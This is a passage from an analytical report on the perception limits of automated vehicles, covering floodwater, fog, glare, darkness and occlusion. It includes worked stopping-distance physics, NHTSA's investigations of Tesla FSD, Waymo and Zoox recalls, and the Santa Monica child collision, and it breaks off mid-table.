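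According to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, a Waymo spokesperson said that the company's cars met active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone. The figure comes from the company through a minor website, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, Waymo could have a high success rate despite a few well-publicized failures. But even a 99.9% success rate would mean 50 failures a week, and an encounter may be only a fire engine passing on the other side of the road. A success rate for closed roads and active scenes would be more informative.

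Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, submitted a recall on the date of the letter because its software might fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into an area of low visibility, particularly at an active emergency scene (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox had already updated the software. The recall was probably not a reaction to the letter, since a company needs time to identify a defect and prepare a remedy.

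Waymo's other November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The reports don't explain what the software did next, but the case shows that a car must do more than recognize a gesture. It must also judge whether an instruction still applies when it can't see the officer, who may have changed it. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

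Morrison's letter relied on NHTSA's general enforcement powers, because federal rules set no specific test for emergency scenes. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency had started work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance since 2017 for their developers. In Congress, Bay Area representative Kevin Mullin proposed national standards that would require companies to communicate better with first responders and local officials in emergencies, SFist reported. Responders or officials could then tell a company to keep its fleet off a street, but the first car may arrive before anyone has sent a message.

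### Water across the lane

A flooded road may have no cones or officers, and the map still shows a normal lane. Water is also hard to measure from a distance. On a wet road, a car travelling at 65 mph needs 120 m (394 ft) to stop. A roof sensor 2 m (7 ft) above the road views water that far away at a shallow angle, at which still water reflects about 90% of the light that strikes it. Most of a lidar pulse therefore bounces away from the car, and a camera records mainly a reflection of the sky.

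Even a system that recognizes water may be unable to estimate its depth. A car with a floor area of 7 m² (75 sq ft) gains about 700 kg (1,540 lb) of lift for every 10 cm (4 in) the water rises above its floor. If it weighs 2,000 kg (4,400 lb) and stays watertight, it floats once the water is about 29 cm (11 in) above the floor. It loses grip well before that, and a current can push it sideways.

Waymo's cars also had trouble deciding whether to stop for floodwater. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026); Engadget places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on "higher speed roadways".

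The speed limit on that road was 40 mph (64 km/h), which is below highway speed as defined in this report. A car doing 40 mph on a wet road needs about 49 m (160 ft) to stop, so it can stop in time if its system recognizes the water at 60 m (197 ft). Under the same braking assumptions, a car doing 65 mph whose system recognized the water at the same distance would enter it at about 49 mph (78 km/h).

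Waymo did not explain why its software slowed vehicles instead of stopping them. One plausible reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops on a faster road may be hit from behind. That reasoning fails for a flood, so the software needs either an estimate of depth or a rule that treats unknown depth as dangerous.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, using weather information and map changes. This was an interim remedy, and the final one was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The restrictions can keep cars away from roads that Waymo knows may flood, but a car that meets unexpected water still depends on its own software to stop.

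## Glare, fog, dust and darkness

A perception system can fail to recognize even familiar objects if its sensors don't capture them clearly. A car in fog is a covariate corner case in Schmidt and colleagues' terms, so training on more foggy images helps. But training can't restore detail that never reached the sensor. How much detail gets through depends on the weather, the type of sensor and, above all, the distance.

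### Glare and the limits of a camera

Each pixel in a camera collects light during an exposure and converts it into electrons. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, it can't record any more light. The camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light it can record in one exposure. A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has 5 electrons of electronic noise covers a range of about 2,000 to 1. The midday sun is several hundred thousand times as bright as the asphalt it shines on, which far exceeds that range.

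A shorter exposure keeps bright areas from saturating but collects less light from dark ones. Suppose the sky near the sun is 1,000 times as bright as the shaded back of a truck. If the exposure is just long enough to fill the sky pixels, each truck pixel collects about 10 electrons. Random variation in the light and electronic noise together amount to about 6 electrons, so the truck barely stands out. Many car cameras combine several exposures to extend the range of brightness they can capture to about a million to one.

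Glare also degrades the image before the light reaches the pixels. Dirt on the glass scatters sunlight into a veil of light across the image. If the veil is four times as bright as the scene behind it, contrast falls to one fifth of its original value. Changing the exposure doesn't help, because it dims or brightens the veil and the scene together.

In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA notes that wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can overcome darkness, and exposure compensation can deal with some light shining into the camera. The agency uses the term "reduced visibility" only for light sources and airborne particles that still prevent the system from classifying objects or the path ahead.

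### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into it. If the object's brightness up close is L0, a fraction exp(−βd) of its light survives a distance d, where β measures how strongly the fog scatters. Scattered daylight of brightness A fills in the rest, so the camera receives

L = L0·exp(−βd) + A·(1 − exp(−βd)).

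Contrast is the difference in brightness between the object and the fog behind it, divided by the brightness of the fog. Subtracting A from both sides and dividing by A gives

C = C0·exp(−βd),

where C0 is the contrast up close. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast survives. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, β is 3 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 150 m (492 ft), β is 0.02 per metre.

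The table applies this formula at the dry-road stopping distances worked out earlier.

| Vehicle and speed | Distance needed to stop | Contrast left, 300 m (984 ft) visibility | Contrast left, 150 m (492 ft) visibility | Contrast left, 75 m (246 ft) visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 25 mph (40 km/h) | 16 m (52 ft) | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| Car, 45 mph (72 km/h) | 44 m (144 ft) | 64% | 41% | 17% |
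| Car, 65 mph (105 km/h) | 85 m (279 ft) | 43% | 18% | 3% |
| Car, 75 mph (121 km/h) | 110 m (362 ft) | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| Loaded truck, 65 mph (105 km/h) | 135 m (442 ft) | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

Halving the visibility in fog squares the fraction of contrast that remains at a given distance, so a thicker patch can suddenly hide a distant car. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but it amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor.

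A car that needs 85 m to stop may not detect an obstacle in time even when visibility is 150 m. Visibility is defined as the distance at which a dark object is just visible, and software may need more contrast than that. If it needs 20%, a black object (C0 = 1) stays detectable out to 80 m (262 ft), and a grey one with half the contrast only to 46 m (151 ft). On a wet road, a car can stop within those distances from at most 52 mph (84 km/h) and 39 mph (62 km/h), respectively.

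### Lidar and radar in fog and dust

Lidar supplies its own light, but its pulse has to cross the fog twice. At 85 m in the same fog, only exp(−3.4), or 3%, of the light that would return in clear air gets back. A lidar that can just detect a dark surface at 200 m (656 ft) in clear air will detect it in fog at the distance d where

exp(−2βd)/d² = 1/200².

When β is 0.02, d is about 60 m (197 ft), which is too short a distance to stop from 65 mph even on a dry road.

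The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, so fog near the car can produce points where there is no object, and a dense cloud of dust or smoke can look like a wall. Software can discard faint or isolated points and keep the last return from each pulse, since a solid object usually lies behind the fog. But the half-metre box described earlier returns only six points at 85 m in clear air, so a filter strict enough to remove the points from fog may also remove those from the box.

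Radar works much better in fog and dust. At 77 GHz its wavelength is 3.9 mm, several hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through almost unaffected. Heavy rain, at 25 mm (1 in) an hour, reduces the power of an echo from 85 m away by only about a third.

The long wavelength also makes radar's picture coarse. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 cm (4 in) wide, that is 2.2 degrees, which spans 0.6 m (2 ft) at a distance of 16 m and 3.3 m (11 ft) at 85 m, almost a full lane. In fog, radar may be the only sensor that detects a stopped car in time, but it may not place the car in the right lane. High-resolution radars spread many antennas over a wider area, and resolving one degree takes a width of about 22 cm (9 in).

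### Beyond the headlights

In the dark, a camera depends on light from street lamps, other vehicles and its own car's headlights. Headlight illumination falls with the square of distance, so an object at 85 m receives about 1/28 as much light from them as one at 16 m.

Low beams point slightly downward to avoid dazzling other drivers. If a lamp sits 0.65 m (26 in) above the road and its beam slopes down by 1%, the top of the beam meets a flat road 65 m (213 ft) ahead. An unlit object farther away receives only stray light. On a dry road, a car can stop within that distance only if it is traveling at 56 mph (90 km/h) or less. High beams reach farther, but the car has to dim them for oncoming traffic. In fog, they can make the camera's view worse because the droplets scatter the extra light back into the camera.

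Tail lights and reflectors remain visible at much greater distances, though they show little of a vehicle's shape. Lidar and radar work as well in the dark as in daylight.

### Blind without knowing it

A car that can't see far enough should slow down or alert its driver. Degradation detection software assesses whether the sensors can still see well enough. It can measure the share of saturated pixels or the sharpness of edges, or use a network trained on images of fog and glare. It can also check whether the camera has detected things that should be there, such as a sign on the stored map or a vehicle the radar is tracking.

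Glare, fog, dust and darkness are difficult for perception systems because an object detector can draw no box both when the road is empty and when a car is hidden. A system can therefore report a clear road when its sensors have captured almost nothing of the scene.

Fog degrades the far part of the scene first. With 150 m visibility, lane lines 16 m ahead keep 73% of their contrast, so the car can steer smoothly and most of the image looks usable. But to stop from 65 mph, the car needs to see about 85 m ahead, and the road at that distance covers only a small strip of the image. A quality score averaged over the whole image can stay high while that strip fades.

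Alerting the driver more readily has a drawback too, because it causes more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and the software flags 95% of the poor minutes but also 5% of the good ones. About 84% of the flagged minutes are then false alarms. Drivers who see the alert mostly in good conditions will learn to ignore it, which gives engineers a reason to raise the threshold or make the alert less intrusive.

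### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system for the camera-only design and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On November 28, 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility while Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's Level 2 system, was engaged.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on October 17, 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and began with four crashes that Tesla had reported in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla reported them under the Standing General Order, a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

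When the agency closed that first stage on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. An alert that late gives a driver at highway speed almost no time to react.

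Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, though the summary doesn't give the number. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it, and the alert was again missing or too late. Detection and the alert failed together, perhaps because the software that finds cars and the software that judges the image depend on the same cameras.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA doesn't claim one. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update probably would not have changed the other six.

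The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Crashes involving fog or glare are harder to count than those in which an airbag fires, because these conditions are easy to overlook in crash data unless someone reviews the video and labels it.

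On the same day, the agency opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's opening summary, published under the same title, raises concerns about the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six recent incidents for further analysis. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) show that NHTSA asked for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026. A request for data doesn't establish that poor visibility played a part, so it would be premature to add these incidents to the nine.

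In 2024, the agency was investigating whether FSD's controls reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its perception and to warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix that defect and keep the car camera-only, if the software reliably detected the problem and warned the driver early enough.

### The July 2026 request

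The engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026) asks Tesla 24 questions. Several concern how long FSD takes to recognize an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alerts, and NHTSA wants the studies behind the decision. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether that change caused more missed detections.

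Tesla's main technical solution for glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company described this in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that have it.

The name suggests that the network receives the raw light measurements from each pixel. Ordinary camera software first converts these into an image for people to look at, which can erase small differences in very bright or very dark areas. Using the raw values could preserve those differences, but it couldn't recover anything from a saturated pixel or remove the haze caused by a dirty windshield. Fog scatters light before it enters the camera, so the method does little to reduce the contrast loss in the table above.

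In one of the 24 questions, NHTSA lists 15 public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks whether each claim matches what the system can do.

Tesla is more cautious in its manuals and its briefings to NHTSA than in its public statements. In both, it says that a human must supervise the car, Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. In May 2024, NHTSA asked the company to "revisit its communications" so that its public statements would be consistent with the manuals and briefings.

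A driver can usually see fog as well as the car can, which gives the supervision argument some support. But a driver can't see the camera's image, and glare that hardly bothers a person may blind a camera mounted elsewhere. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to step in.

Most of Tesla's fuller defence is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers secret "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one later answer has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

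The July letter set a deadline of August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight answers, including those on photon-counting, the individual crashes and false braking. As of early autumn 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### The case for cameras alone

Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough for a car. He also said that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes both claims and replies that there is no reason to limit a car to human senses.

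People drive by sight, which supports relying on cameras in ordinary conditions. The comparison gives little support in fog, where people also see badly and careful drivers slow down. A camera-only car could slow down too, but it would first have to detect the fog, which FSD allegedly fails to do.

The argument about noise has merit, because a conventional radar can confuse a stopped car with a bridge, so adding one gives the software more false echoes to sort out. Each extra sensor also needs its own calibration and cleaning. Cost matters too, especially for a company that sells its cars to private buyers. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate a tenfold difference in hardware cost between a whole Waymo robotaxi and a Tesla, but adding a single radar would cost far less than that difference.

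Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) published private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla chose pure vision, and that combining cameras with ordinary radar would make the cars less safe. Electrek's editor replied that high-resolution radars were already available. Electrek also says that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

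During the first stage, Tesla gave NHTSA the document named in that headline. The agency calls it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection. Electrek concludes that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the public has seen only the document's title.

### Would radar or lidar have helped?

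The 200 m lidar above reaches only about 60 m in moderately thick fog, so Jalopnik is too generous in saying that poor visibility has little effect on lidar. It says the same of radar, which is largely true in fog and dust. Lidar helps most in darkness. It also handles glare well, because it detects its own pulses in a narrow band of wavelengths.

Radar would be most useful for spotting a vehicle ahead in fog or dust, like those that FSD lost or never detected. Radar also separates moving vehicles from roadside clutter best. It is less certain that radar would have helped in the crash that killed a pedestrian, because a person returns a much weaker echo than a car.

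Even with radar, the software has to estimate how reliable each sensor is. Suppose a radar echo has a 50% chance of being a stopped car, and the camera detects nothing there. In clear air, the camera would detect 95% of stopped cars at that distance, so the missing detection cuts the probability to about 5%. In fog, the camera might detect only 20%, and the probability would fall only to 44%. (Both results assume that the camera never reports a car that isn't there.) If the software doesn't recognize the fog, it uses the 5% figure and dismisses a car that the radar has detected. The software therefore still needs to detect degradation, but radar makes this easier, because repeated disagreement between the two sensors is a sign that one of them is degraded.

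Recent failures of cars with several sensors support this caution. Both Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes carried radar as well as a camera, and neither braked for a stopped car at night. Zoox's robotaxis carry lidar, radar and cameras, yet the company had to recall them in July 2026 because they might drive into heavy smoke. The extra sensors may still have been useful, since nobody can say how many other crashes they prevented.

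Tesla's crash statistics don't settle the question in favour of cameras either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles (8.2 to 9.2 million km) between crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag. Tesla's estimate for the average US car is about 699,000 miles (1.1 million km), which gives FSD a roughly sevenfold advantage. That advantage falls to about 2.5-fold when FSD is compared with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, which travelled about 2.1 million miles (3.4 million km) between such crashes.

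These figures come from the company, cover a system that a person supervises, and combine all weather. Suppose 1% of miles are in poor visibility, and that manual driving is equally risky in all conditions. If FSD crashed five times as often as a manual driver in poor visibility and about a third as often elsewhere, its overall record would still be 2.5 times better. A system can therefore have a good average and still perform badly in fog. The nine crashes don't establish that FSD's weakness is that large, because NHTSA has not published how many miles the cars drove in such conditions.

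A more direct comparison would be to place the same obstacles in fog of measured density and record the distance at which each set of sensors detects them, along with any false alarms. The public file on EA26002 contains no such results. In its eighth question, NHTSA asked Tesla for its maximum detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, or for comparable test data if Tesla never measured them. The agency postponed some other answers but not this one, so it was due on August 12.

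## Hazards hidden behind other vehicles, bends and crests

Occlusion occurs when one object hides another from the sensors. In fog, a little light from a stopped car may still reach the camera, but a truck in between blocks all of it, and a better camera or lidar would not help. Even if the sensors work perfectly and the software identifies everything in view, the car may be heading for something it can't detect. Its safety then depends on how the software treats hidden space. The car will sometimes drive too fast to stop if the software treats that space as empty, but it will hardly move in traffic if the software treats every hidden spot as occupied.

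### When the vehicle ahead swerves

On a freeway, the vehicle directly ahead is often what blocks the view. Suppose a car is stopped in the lane and two vehicles approach it at 65 mph (105 km/h), one behind the other. The leader swerves 1.5 seconds before it would hit the stopped car, when it is 44 m (143 ft) away. If the follower keeps a two-second gap, it is another 58 m (191 ft) back, so it has about 102 m (334 ft) to stop. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, it needs 85 m (279 ft). With a one-second gap, it has only 73 m (238 ft) and hits the stopped car at about 27 mph (44 km/h).

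Let g be the follower's gap in seconds and s the time the leader leaves itself before impact. The follower has a distance of v(g + s), which must be at least its stopping distance. Dividing both by v gives

g ≥ t + v/2a − s.

The gap a car needs therefore grows with speed, even when measured in seconds. In the table, s is fixed at 1.5 seconds, and the delays and braking rates are those from the earlier examples.

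| Follower | Smallest gap that allows a stop | Result with a 1 s gap | Result with a 2 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 25 mph (40 km/h), dry road | None | Stops | Stops |
| Car, 65 mph (105 km/h), dry road | 1.4 s | Hits at 27 mph (44 km/h) | Stops |
| Car, 75 mph (121 km/h), dry road | 1.8 s | Hits at 40 mph (64 km/h) | Stops |
| Car, 65 mph, wet road | 2.6 s | Hits at 44 mph (70 km/h) | Hits at 27 mph (44 km/h) |
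| Level 2 car, 65 mph, dry road, only the driver brakes | 2.4 s | Hits at 50 mph (80 km/h) | Hits at 27 mph (44 km/h) |
| Loaded truck, 65 mph, dry road | 3.1 s | Hits at 50 mph (80 km/h) | Hits at 36 mph (58 km/h) |

These results are optimistic because they assume the follower sees the stopped car as soon as the leader starts to swerve. A vehicle needs about 1.6 seconds to move 2 m (7 ft) sideways, and it blocks much of the view for the first half of that time. If the view opens 0.8 seconds late, the car with a two-second gap on a dry road has 78 m (257 ft) left and hits the stopped car at 20 mph (32 km/h). The example also assumes the software recognizes the stopped car at once, although such systems have hit stopped cars that were in plain view for many seconds. Testers stage the same scenario on tracks with dummy cars.

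A system could treat a swerve by the vehicle ahead as a warning and start slowing before it detects the hazard. That would recover most of the lost time, but the car would also slow whenever a driver ahead changed lanes late for an exit.

### What a following distance assumes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules associated with Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. Its rule for following distance assumes that the leader may brake suddenly, but no harder than some limit B. If both cars travel at speed v and the follower does not accelerate while it responds, the rule reduces to

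d = vt + v²/2a − v²/2B.

At 65 mph, with B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 32 m (105 ft), or 1.1 seconds. The last term shortens this gap by the 53 m (173 ft) that the leader would cover while braking to a halt. If the leader instead swerves 1.5 seconds before reaching a stopped car, that car is only 44 m ahead of the leader, and a follower that obeyed the rule would still hit it at about 23 mph (38 km/h).

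A developer could remove this weakness by treating every vehicle ahead as stationary. The gap at 65 mph would then be 85 m, or 2.9 seconds. The RSS paper rejects this because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". The objection is reasonable, since a lane with cars 2.9 seconds apart carries about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with 2,900 at 1.1 seconds. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that such settings strike a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

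*Lane level context and hidden space characterization for autonomous driving* (2021) proposes a similar assumption for labelling hidden space. It treats the area just ahead of a moving vehicle as probably free, because drivers normally keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. The assumption fails when a driver gets too close to an obstacle and swerves at the last moment, which is when the following vehicle needs to know that the space ahead is not free.

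### Bends and crests

On a bend, a wall or rock face on the inside limits how far ahead the sensors can see. If the lane has radius R and the wall stands a distance m from the line the sensor follows, the longest line of sight just grazes the wall. On a gentle bend, the visible stretch of lane is about

S = √(8Rm).

On a bend with a radius of 500 m (1,640 ft) and a wall 2.5 m (8 ft) away, the sight distance S is 100 m (328 ft). A car can stop within that distance from up to 71 mph (114 km/h) on a dry road and 59 mph (95 km/h) on a wet one. A loaded truck on a dry road can do so from up to 55 mph (88 km/h).

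Over a crest, the road itself blocks the view. For a sensor at height h₁ and an object of height h₂, the sight distance is

S = √(2R) × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where R is now the radius of the crest. With a radius of 2,000 m (6,562 ft), a windshield camera 1.4 m (4.6 ft) above the road first sees the roof of a 1.5 m (5 ft) tall car from 152 m (500 ft). It sees the top of a 0.2 m (8 in) strip of tyre from only 103 m (338 ft), too late to stop from 65 mph in the wet. A bumper radar 0.5 m (20 in) above the road has a line of sight to the car from 122 m (401 ft). At these distances only the top edge is in view, and the software may need to see more before it responds.

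Unlike a truck, a crest stays in one place, so a car with an accurate map can work out the sight distance in advance and slow down early. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a driverless car approaching a known crest at about 34 mph (54 km/h). Near the top, the car's view shrank from 50 m (164 ft) to 15 m (49 ft). They compared three versions of a planner, with and without a stationary car behind the crest.

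The first planner considered only visible objects, kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second added a safety filter, which checks whether the planned path could hit a hidden vehicle. The filter let the car continue for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. On an empty road, the car then sped up sharply until the filter intervened again. The third planner took the filter's limits into account from the start, slowed smoothly and could still stop. With the study's 0.2-second delay and maximum braking of 5 m/s², a car that sees 15 m ahead has to slow to about 25 mph (41 km/h) to be able to stop within that distance.

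The simulation covered one lane and assumed the car perceived everything in view perfectly. It shows that planning ahead can replace emergency braking, but the car still has to slow down.

### Working out what could be hidden

In a one-way lane, the worst case is a hidden stationary car, but at a junction a hidden road user may be moving towards the self-driving car's path. The software can place imaginary road users in the hidden space and calculate everywhere they could reach in the next few seconds. If it considers every possible position and speed, the car may have to drive very slowly.

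Memory of earlier frames helps to rule out some possible hidden hazards. If a hidden vehicle could have reached its supposed position only by crossing road that was visibly empty a moment ago, it can't be there. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) applied this test to eight recorded scenes. Extending the memory from one earlier frame to 20 cut the number of possible hidden vehicles by 18% and the number of possible pedestrians by 22%, so most of the possibilities remained.

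A planner can also prepare two paths, one to follow if nobody appears and a fallback if somebody does. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this at a simulated intersection with blocked views. With two paths prepared, the car crossed in 12.5 seconds, 24% and 30% faster than with two more cautious planners, while a version that ignored hidden areas crashed.

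### How much speed caution costs

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly in *OnCue*. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic from a Waymo dataset, and controlled when each came into view and when it would reach the path of a reference car. A search program then tried up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. They counted a test as avoidable only by anticipation if no combination was safe once the hazard was visible, but one would have been safe with an earlier view.

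Three versions of a simple rule-based driver took these tests. The distances show how far each drove in four seconds with the hazard removed.

| Driver | Collisions with hidden vehicles | Distance, vehicle tests | Collisions with hidden pedestrians | Distance, pedestrian tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible traffic | 100% | 62.7 m (206 ft) | 100% | 40.9 m (134 ft) |
| Always drives slower | 11.1% | 36.7 m (120 ft) | 11.6% | 23.9 m (78 ft) |
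| Adds imaginary hidden hazards | 16.0% | 49.3 m (162 ft) | 23.7% | 17.1 m (56 ft) |

In the vehicle tests, reasoning about hidden hazards prevented 84% of the collisions and lowered the average speed from 35 to 28 mph (56 to 44 km/h). Driving slower everywhere prevented slightly more collisions but lowered the average speed by twice as much. In the pedestrian tests, however, the driver that reasoned about hidden hazards was both less safe and slower overall than the one that reduced its speed everywhere.

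The collision rate was 100% largely because Ma and colleagues kept only cases in which reacting was too late. The safety gain in everyday driving would be much smaller, while the car would drive more slowly whether or not anyone was hidden. The study also included only 31 vehicle tests, all in simulation and mostly well below highway speed.

Some crashes with hidden road users can be avoided even after the road user comes into view. Ma and colleagues examined 56 collisions that a research planner had when its view was blocked but avoided when it could see through the obstruction. In 35 of them, a safe response was still possible once the hazard appeared. Training can improve such responses. In tests where reacting was enough to avoid a collision, a learned planner trained on safe responses hit the hazard 24% of the time, compared with 78% for one given extra training only on ordinary driving.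 The planner trained on safe responses also covered 18% less distance.

### Getting information from beyond the obstruction

Radar can sometimes detect a vehicle beyond the one ahead. Its waves pass under the leader, bouncing between the road and the vehicle's underside, and return the same way. The echo is faint and varies with the leader's ground clearance. This method is most useful when the hidden vehicle is moving and brakes suddenly, because its changing speed distinguishes it from its surroundings. It helps least when the leader swerves around a stopped car, because software may discard the stopped car's echo.

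Messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment avoid this problem. In *ITS Fairy*, Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) simulated a roadside service that collects reports of what each vehicle has detected. If a vehicle hasn't reported an object on a collision course with it, the service sends it the object's position and speed. In one test, two vehicles approached a merge with a building between them. At 75 mph (120 km/h), the service raised the median warning margin from at most 0.08 seconds to 3.83 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 128 m (419 ft) in 3.83 seconds, slightly more than the 110 m (362 ft) it needs to stop on a dry road.

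When the service checked for missing objects ten times a second, the benefit remained even with 80% of the messages lost. With one check a second, the same loss removed most of the benefit at 62 to 75 mph (100 to 120 km/h). On average, a message then gets through only every five seconds, and a car at 75 mph travels 168 m (550 ft) in that time. Wang and colleagues dropped messages independently, but losses on real radio links often come in bursts, so the service may perform worse in practice. It also can't warn of a stopped car that no connected vehicle or sensor has reported.

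### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

At low speed, reacting quickly can make up for much of what the sensors couldn't see. In Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo struck a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The child had minor injuries and walked to the sidewalk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The same braking over the same distance would only slow a car from 65 mph (105 km/h) to 63 mph (101 km/h).

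Waymo said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That is plausible. If the Waymo took half a second to respond and then braked at 6 m/s², the child would have come into view about 8 m (26 ft) away. A person driving at the same speed and braking equally hard would have hit the child at 14 mph if they took about 0.85 seconds to respond, which is quick for a surprised driver.

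The comparison has a weakness, because it puts the human in "this same situation", which apparently includes the Waymo's approach speed. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. Under the same assumptions, even the slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from 13 mph (21 km/h). So the model may show that Waymo's car reacts faster than a person without showing that it drove carefully enough.

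Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that how much a car should slow beside parked vehicles is a design decision. They calculated the speed at which an automated vehicle could still stop for a pedestrian stepping out, and found that it would have to slow dramatically even without worst-case assumptions. On their reading, the RSS criteria for such collisions may require speeds below 10 km/h (6 mph) near hidden areas. Even prudent human drivers rarely go that slowly. They want a public debate about which assumptions are acceptable, because a developer's choice sets the speed of a whole fleet.

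NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the collision with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The federal investigation was still open on June 18, 2026, according to Geo News (2026).

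## What happens when the system knows it cannot cope

A car approaching a blind crest can calculate how far ahead it will see and slow down enough to stop within that distance. Estimating how likely its software is to be wrong about an object or a lane is harder. If the software detects a problem, the car can slow down first. A Level 2 or Level 3 system then warns the driver, while a Level 4 vehicle can get advice from a remote worker or stop by itself.

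All of this takes time, during which the car keeps moving:

| Step | Time | Distance at 25 mph (40 km/h) | Distance at 65 mph (105 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
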